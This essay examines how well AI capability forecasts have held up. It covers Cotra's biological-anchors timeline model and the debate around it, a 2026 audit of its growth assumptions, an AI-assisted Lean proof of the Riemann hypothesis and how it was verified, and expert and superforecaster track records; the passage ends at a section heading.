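In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, tried to include the cost of training. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by calculating when a developer could afford to train one giant neural network with that effect using 2020 methods.

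The blogger Scott Alexander explains Cotra's calculation in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on roughly one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one arithmetic operation, so the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁵ estimate by ten because she expected machines to use computation less efficiently than brains do.

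That is the computation needed to run the system. To estimate the computation needed to train it, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Operations (median) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
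| Genome | A network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that waits up to 32 years for feedback | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by the research group Epoch AI, and the weights come from Alexander. Epoch AI gives the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

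The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. Alexander's examples are a slot machine, which pays out or doesn't within a second, and a new company, which may take ten years to succeed or fail. When feedback takes longer, each lesson uses more computation. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports that technical reviewers disputed this part of the analysis most. A person may take hours to write an essay, but a model that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay might write a whole one by repeating that step.

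A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does 10²⁴ in the billion seconds up to age 32, only about ten times what it took to train GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. Cotra raised the 10²⁴ figure to 10²⁸, partly because if so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. To estimate the computation done over the course of evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ operations a second for each animal. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals are so much rarer that they hardly affect the total.

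### From operations to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ operations would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected that to change in three ways:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

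Suppose that algorithms, like prices, improve by half every 2.5 years. The cost then falls to a quarter in each such period. There are eight of these between 2020 and 2040, so the cost in 2040 is

$10¹⁶ ÷ 4⁸ ≈ $150 billion.

By then, spending on the largest run has reached about $180 billion, so somebody can afford 10³³ operations by about 2040.

Cotra put most of her probability on larger requirements than this, and she assumed that prices and algorithms would eventually stop improving. Her combined estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

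### The 20-watt brain

Yudkowsky objected to predicting when human-level AI will arrive from estimates of the brain's computation. He wrote that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use electricity so differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either of them uses it.

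In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no good measure of knowledge and almost no idea how it affects the computing power needed. Counting synapses doesn't help, because it only shows how much computing power an evolved brain needs.

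He also thought that 2050 was too late, because researchers would keep finding cheaper methods. He admitted some tension between calling a calculation uninformative and saying which way it errs, and said that his own shorter timelines came from a separate view of the field. (His record was not spotless either. As a teenager in 1999 he had named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself into something far beyond people.)

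Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that the calculation gives a rough latest date for AI, whichever design succeeds, and that Yudkowsky had treated it as a prediction. Training a giant network by trial and error is a crude way to build AI, he argued, and by the time developers can afford it, they will probably have used it or found something cheaper. Cotra had made this argument herself, though she still used the result as a central estimate because she also saw reasons for delay. Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI systems became steadily more capable as they used more power, and had reached insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought this pattern did roughly hold for computation.

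Cotra's date is a limit only if the crude method can work. Yudkowsky doubted that it could, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Language models have since gone far beyond the actual GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view but doesn't quite settle the matter. Developers have also changed how they train the models, so nobody has tested the 2020 method on its own at the scale Cotra had in mind.

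### Growth was much faster than the forecasts assumed

By 2026 there were enough data to check some of Cotra's inputs. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, discusses John Crox's audit of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development. Alexander applies most of the findings to Cotra's report as well.

The audit compares forecast and actual growth in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Training computation had grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3, so effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Alexander says the forecasters had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of only about 3.6 a year. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they had expected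 algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

Alexander puts the distance Cotra's forecast had to cover at twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve factors of ten. That would take effective compute from about 10²³ operations, GPT-3's level, to 10³⁵. The time this takes is

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years at the assumed rate, and 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years at the observed rate.

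Counting from 2020, these give arrival dates of 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was 2052, ten years later than the first date, because her growth rates slow down. Once spending doubles only every two years, while hardware prices and the compute that algorithms need each halve every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take about 31 years, which gives 2051. This is close to her median partly by luck, since she assumed faster growth before 2025 and slower growth after that.

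Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of programs that recognise objects in photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, fell 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on something so broad.

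Later research suggested the opposite. Progress is slower on tasks where researchers have already made the easy improvements, as they had with matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve. But her adjustment explains only part of the error. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, effective compute in her forecast would have grown about 3.2 times a year, and the simple sum would have given 2044.

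Crox got a date of about 2030 from Davidson's model by using observed growth rates and lowering the effective compute required for full automation. Alexander presents the date as the effect of correcting the growth rates, but by Crox's account, that correction alone moved full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought. That change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. The figure of 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios.

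The audit shows that important inputs were wrong, and that the same kind of model gives a much earlier date with better inputs. The 2052 estimate could still be right, since transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026 and might still take decades.

### Was run-time reasoning a new paradigm?

Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model can then do better on a hard question by using more computation when answering. Cotra's calculation covers only the computation used in training, and people disagree about whether this new method is the kind of change that Yudkowsky said would make the calculation useless.

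Alexander thinks it isn't. He accepts that the new method brought a visible jump in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting something much bigger. He also thinks the jump is probably too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that reasoning at run time was exactly what he had described. Each new generation of GPT models had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, until GPT-5, which probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. The defenders say reasoning at run time produced much of the progress that would otherwise have required larger training runs. Others answered that the method gave about two years of progress almost free but can't keep doing so, because longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

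In 2021, Yudkowsky set a lower bar for a paradigm shift than Alexander does. His example was better ways to train a network in separate parts, and he said that "even a relatively small paradigm shift like that" would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs faster than by half every two years. Costs did fall faster than that. But by this standard, rapid algorithmic progress alone may count as a paradigm shift, and Cotra's model can account for that with a different number. Run-time reasoning is a better example for Yudkowsky because it moves computation from training to use, which no number in her model represents. It is still a fairly modest example, since the systems that reason this way are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, much as Cotra expected.

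### How much of the error came from the brain

Moravec assumed that a computer as fast as the brain would be nearly enough for human-level AI, and the date he predicted was at least 16 years too early.

Cotra's forecast, by contrast, seems too late, and its best-documented mistake comes from a study of image recognition rather than from the comparison with brains. That comparison still affected her date because it informed her estimate of the computation needed for training. If Crox's lower requirement is right, using it instead of 10³⁵ would bring her date forward by at most seven years at her own growth rate. Correcting the growth rate alone brings it forward by 19 years. In Davidson's model, the two corrections matter about equally, or the requirement matters slightly more. The biological anchors may therefore account for a quarter to half of the error, though the higher figure depends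 heavily on Crox's guess that AI could do 2.5% of research tasks.

The choice among anchors hardly matters. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. Cotra's method of comparing machines with brains is a less obvious problem, which Alexander raises in *Open Thread 422*, crediting a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. One of her estimates was that machines would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on how much computation a chip does per watt. (Her final penalty was only tenfold because she also compared existing AI systems with animals.) Schneider-Joseph says most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier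 or later.

The starting year matters because Cotra reduced the requirement for each year of algorithmic progress after 2020. Someone who had made the same estimate in 2000 would have started these reductions 20 years earlier. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, the requirement would have fallen 256-fold by 2020, equivalent to about six years at her growth rate. Comparing kidneys with dialysis machines doesn't show which starting year is right.

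Work on the biology may also have left less time for estimating growth rates. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing early that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

A more sceptical explanation is that forecasters adjust a model like this until the date sounds reasonable. Yudkowsky cites an old joke, which he attributes to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away, and 2050 was 30 years away in 2020. The model is flexible enough to allow this. Alexander changed several inputs to suit his own views in 2022 and got about 2065, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remembers changing inputs to suit his and getting about 2030. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) says that the model's results had been close to Cotra's overall view at the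 time. She then moved her median to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events. But Alexander found little sign that she had chosen the crucial number to get a particular date, since the Hernandez and Brown study was almost the only evidence available on algorithmic progress in modern AI.

Forecasts that didn't start from the brain did not predict an earlier arrival. In a survey of 352 AI experts conducted before Cotra's report, the median forecast for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2062. Participants in a later Forecasting Research Institute tournament predicted some of the quantities Cotra had used. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, while hers for 2025 was $1 billion. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, they also expected transformative AI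 even later than her model implied when it used their numbers.

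## Research mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis in 2026

Brain-based forecasts are hard to grade because people disagree about what would count as transformative AI. It is much easier to tell whether somebody has proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out long lists of them and guessed that there are about x ÷ ln x primes up to x, where ln is the natural logarithm. A refined version of his formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, about 130 more than the actual 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never gets much bigger than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

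Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s can be a complex number. Such a number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it corresponds to a point on a plane. (The sum only works where the real part is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to the rest of the plane.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many points whose real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that every zero between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½. A zero with real part b can throw the count of primes off by about xᵇ, so zeros further to the right would make the primes less regular.

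According to an August 2026 paper that lists Claude as its author, Riemann thought the hypothesis very likely true but did not pursue a proof, because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

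### What people expected

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he was "pretty sure" that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. He doubted that a computer could settle it by checking a huge number of cases, which is how people proved that four colours are enough for any map. He could imagine clever people solving such a problem with extremely powerful AI tools.

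Tao also said that mathematicians working on a hard problem try an idea, see where it fails, and build on whatever survives. The AI systems of the time, he said, mostly tried and failed over and over, and forgot everything when a new session began. He was talking about what a proof would need, not when it would come. Someone who concluded from his remarks that a proof was far off would have been making the prerequisite assumption.

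A week before the proof, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2035. Mowshowitz reports that it was still in the 2040s in July. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation just before the proof was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than it had been a week earlier. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

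Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the chance on one prediction market that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### Mayland's forecast

These numbers came with little reasoning, but Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who predicted the spread of driverless taxis, explained his. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland said 2%, 40% and 80%.

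In his interview with FRI, he starts from a base rate. By his rough count, the seven Millennium problems have been around for about 100 years on average, and people have solved one. He then considers AI's scores on mathematics tests, but finds it hard to draw conclusions from them because Millennium problems need "intense, deep thought, over very long time spans". Here he judges the machine's task by what it demands of a person. But he also knows about Moravec's paradox, and says a problem he finds extremely hard might be relatively easy for a system with massive computing power. He tries not to let his own sense of difficulty bias his forecast, and guesses he is more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

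A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids. OpenAI announced a solution to that problem in September 2026, so Hassabis was wrong about the company but only two or three months off on the date. He presumably based his estimate on his own team's progress.

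The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both the panel's experts and its superforecasters. Forecasters often grade such probabilities by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1. Lower scores are better. If the answer for 2030 is yes, Mayland will score (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 and the median superforecaster will score (1 − 0.205)² ≈ 0.63.

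The answer could still be no, even though the proofs exist, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises it. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it has recognised as solved. Mayland gave 2027 a probability of nearly zero because of this rule, and he suspects it also lowered the panel's estimates for 2030. The panel's 20% is therefore poor evidence of how hard its members thought the mathematics would be for AI.

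### The proofs that came first

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough", but one followed soon after.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | The unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is false | OpenAI |
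| August | A new theorem about the zeta function | Claude, with Anthropic staff |
| 7 September | A frictionless fluid under a smooth outside force can "blow up" | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Papers on 372 open problems | OpenAI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude |

Anthropic says that Claude found the August theorem as a by-product, after being asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself, which it failed to prove.

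The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 3 September Tao (2026) wrote that a mostly AI-generated solution was increasingly realistic, and five days later OpenAI announced a solution. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, recalls writing the night before the announcement that mathematics had reached a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

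OpenAI's October release suggests that it isn't, or not yet. Reports put the total at around 370 or around 700, depending on whether they count problems or papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems, or about 234, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. Some of the proofs had mistakes. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

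One paper in the release, on the Riemann hypothesis, proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above ⅞. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin part of the region between 0 and 1. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The new theorem limits the error in predicting that number to roughly 10²¹, or about 5%, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹². Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a theorem without also proving the hypothesis. Experts had thus assumed a prerequisite within mathematics itself that turned out to be unnecessary.

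The hypothesis was still open, but after 6 October a forecast of 2035 was hard to defend. Part of the nine-year error may come from forecasters reacting slowly to news, which would be a different mistake from assuming that a machine must find the problem as hard as people do.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published his proof without a paper, as code in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. According to Maier, volunteers who unpacked the proof found 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The files also prove the same statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

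Nobody has to read 17 million lines to check such a proof. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. But people still have to make sure that the kernel is checking the right thing. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through them:

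1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

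The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one kernel checked the whole exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

A successful check shows that the theorem is true, but not that any prose published with the code is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing nothing in prose.

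He first said he had held back a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary.

He was right, at least for the Lean code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the new version the next day.

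### Did Claude work like a mathematician?

The rewrite shows that the argument didn't need 17 million lines, although the length was the proof's most obviously inhuman feature. Alpöge had been careless about length and had made the proof longer partly for fun, so its length wasn't a sign of an alien way of reasoning.

The amount of trial and error is better evidence that the model works differently from mathematicians. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took three hours of computing, during which the model wrote between one and 20 million tokens (pieces of words). Even one million tokens is about 750,000 words, far more than a person would write out on one problem. A mathematician also couldn't try 4,000 major open problems and keep the few hundred successes. Still, the model searched far less than Deep Blue did. Only 78 of the 372 results were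 counterexamples, the kind of result a machine can most easily find by trying many cases. The rest were mostly general arguments.

Lean made a bigger difference to what Alpöge could publish. According to Maier, he writes openly that he has not mastered large parts of the proof. Without machine checking, hardly anyone would have believed him. An expert told Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that Alpöge's short description "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

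Lean may also have supplied some of what Tao found missing in March. Once Lean has verified a lemma, anyone can use it in a later session without remembering its proof. A model that retains nothing between sessions can therefore build on earlier work, as long as someone saves the files. This is a guess about how the work went, but it would explain how a system without a mathematician's memory could take part in a proof with so many steps.

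The main idea came from human mathematics. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems. The analogue can be proved by showing that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero that counts at least ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

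Mathematicians can find a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but the original hypothesis is about whole numbers, which nobody knows how to differentiate. Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

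So the step that startled him was an unusual use of a known tool to extend a known method. The rest of the proof also relies heavily on earlier results. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that on a first look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to the study of symmetry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

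The September result on frictionless fluids also built on earlier work by mathematicians. Tao (2026) explains that Alpöge and Buckmaster extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The approach adds small, fast ripples to a flow, lets the slower motion amplify them until they dominate, then repeats with still faster ripples. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture also used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to the leading mathematician Tim Gowers.

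Overall, the Riemann proof is more like AlphaGo's play than Deep Blue's. It combines ideas that mathematicians recognise in a way none of them had tried. The proof connected areas in a new way and came from a clever person with a powerful AI tool, which fits Tao's remarks in March. People who expected a proof to need deep mathematical ideas were right about that, and were wrong only if they also thought machines were decades away from contributing any.

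### How much Alpöge contributed

Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He says he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and he quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who says that Alpöge made the right choices at the right time. Kakaes agrees that this result seems to have needed an expert, unlike other recent ones. Most of OpenAI's October results, for example, came from a single prompt.

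Marcus is probably right about the models of November 2026, but nobody has shown it. The dated steps in Alpöge's letter cover only 41 days, from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November, although he and Claude had been working together on other things for months. We can't tell from such a fast project whether the same model, working alone for a year, would have found the same combination. Marcus also counts the supposed 250,000 pages against the proof, but that objection mostly no longer applies.

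The proof resolves forecasts of when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but forecasts of when AI would prove it without expert help are still open.

People working without AI were not close behind. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

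### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding it.

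In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) argues that the proxy used to work because proofs were scarce and usually took a lot of human expertise, so anyone who solved a famous problem almost always understood it. Judging AI by the problems it solves assumes the same is true of machines, which is the transfer assumption. David Holmes, who helped draft a declaration on AI and authorship in mathematics, told Kakaes that the idea of an author had combined many things. An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it and could answer questions about it. Claude supplied some of the ideas and much of the text, but three days after the release nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

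The difference between solving and understanding also helps explain why a proof could come so early. Tao says mathematical problems suit AI because computers can check the answers, the work needs no physical experiments, and a huge literature is available in digital form. AI companies therefore put a lot of effort into mathematics. These advantages don't depend on how long people have failed to solve a problem. Understanding is much harder to check by machine, so by the same reasoning it should come later.

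Human understanding of the proof may not come much later than the proof itself. Tao told Patel in March that people would take apart giant Lean proofs and look for more elegant versions, and Sernau's rewrite appeared within five days. By 22 November Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

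## What the cases share and what forecasting records show

The six cases compare as follows.

| Case | Main assumption | What worked | Error in the date | Ability found missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Prerequisite, difficulty | Fast search, with hand-tuned scoring of positions | From 30 years too early to 23 too late | Everything outside chess |
| Translation and pronoun puzzles | Prerequisite | Neural networks trained on large amounts of text | Too late, since Bar-Hillel ruled success out altogether | Reliable use of everyday knowledge |
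| Go | Prerequisite, difficulty | Trained networks that guide a tree search | Up to 81 years too late | Seeing that a ring of stones is about to die |
| Driving and radiology | Difficulty (driving), transfer (radiology) | Lidar, maps and remote help; networks trained on labelled scans | Mostly too early, by three years or more for driving | Recognising a closed road; the rest of a radiologist's job |
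| Human-level AI | Brain-compute | Not settled | Moravec at least 16 years too early, Cotra probably too late | Not settled |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not on record | A language model, an expert guide and a proof checker | 9 years too late | Explaining the whole proof |

In every case where a machine has done the task, it has lacked something that a person with the same skill would have. The direction of the forecasting errors is much less consistent. Forecasts were too late when they assumed machines would first need a human faculty, such as intuition in Go, and too early when they assumed driving would be easy for machines because it is easy for people. Simon and Newell also started from what people need to play chess, but their forecast was 30 years too early because they thought machines nearly had it. Whether a human-anchored forecast is too early or too late depends on both what the forecaster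 thinks the task requires and how close the forecaster thinks machines are to having it.

Several forecasters correctly identified something a machine would need, as Hyatt did with chess knowledge, but misjudged how much of it was needed or how a machine could get it.

To see how often any of this happens, we need forecasts that somebody collected before the results were in.

### The 2022 tournament

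From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They forecast and debated in four stages, partly in teams, and FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for writing reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

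By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, including four about AI capabilities. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
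| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes. They aren't independent, because one general improvement in language models could produce all four, so the outcomes may count as only one surprise.

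Both groups were least surprised by the reading test and most surprised by the Olympiad. This order fits the difficulty assumption, since most people can answer questions about a passage they have just read and hardly anyone can win an Olympiad medal. But with only four questions, and a different threshold for each, the order could easily be due to chance.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. General scepticism about new technology therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. But these forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high even though nobody judges a carbon-capture plant by what a person can do, so people can be badly wrong about a technology without comparing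 it to themselves.

### Surveys of researchers and a monthly panel

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey, so the median was about 28 years too late.

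The figure of 28 years is less certain than it looks, because answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 round, reported by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116. The two questions differ too little to justify a gap of 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. If the 2024 survey did, the typical researcher's date was later than 2054.

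FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of Mayland's forecasts on taxis and mathematics, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Each month they answer questions, usually with a low, a middle and a high estimate, and explain their answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

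One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. According to Todd, AI scored 94% in September 2026.

The panel's experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Differences between computer scientists, economists and the other groups were small. This weakens the case that the errors come from not knowing how AI works, since the computer scientists presumably knew.

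### Todd's scoring

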